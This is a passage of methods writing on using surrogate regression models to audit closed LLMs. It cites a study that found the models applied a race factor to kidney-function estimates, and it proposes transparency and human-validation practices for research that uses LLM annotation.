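Researchers who have to use a closed model can still learn about it by varying its inputs. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, generated descriptions of 20,000 imaginary patients and asked three LLMs to estimate how well each patient's kidneys filtered blood. They then fitted a surrogate model, a simple regression that predicts an LLM's estimate from the patient's details.

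They chose the form of a standard medical formula, which multiplies together factors for age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An older version also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, an adjustment that medical researchers have since rejected. The surrogates showed how much each LLM still adjusted for race. The factor was 1.153 for GPT-4, so its estimates were about 15 percent higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same age, sex and creatinine. It was 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than in the rejected formula, and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

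All three models are old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones, but the method would suit annotation well. A researcher could give an LLM the same speeches with the speaker's party changed, then regress its labels on party. If the labels changed, she would know before any human coding that the LLM's errors might be related to the variable she wants to study.

A surrogate only partly overcomes a model's secrecy. It can reveal the influence of party because the researcher varied party, but not that of a cue she left out, such as sarcasm. It also misses some details of the model's behavior. The LLMs' kidney estimates tended to cluster around particular values, while the surrogates' were spread evenly. A surrogate describes only the version of the model that answered the prompts, so the researcher has to repeat the exercise after every update.

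For a finding based on an LLM's labels to count as knowledge, researchers have to use one model version for the whole collection and report it, along with the codebook and settings. They also have to report every model and prompt they tried and the result each gave, so that readers can judge whether the finding is stable or was selected from many results. Most importantly, people must code a random sample using the same definitions, and the researchers must use these labels to correct the estimate and publish them with the LLM's. The LLM can then remain opaque, and even closed, as long as the claim is about the texts they sampled from.
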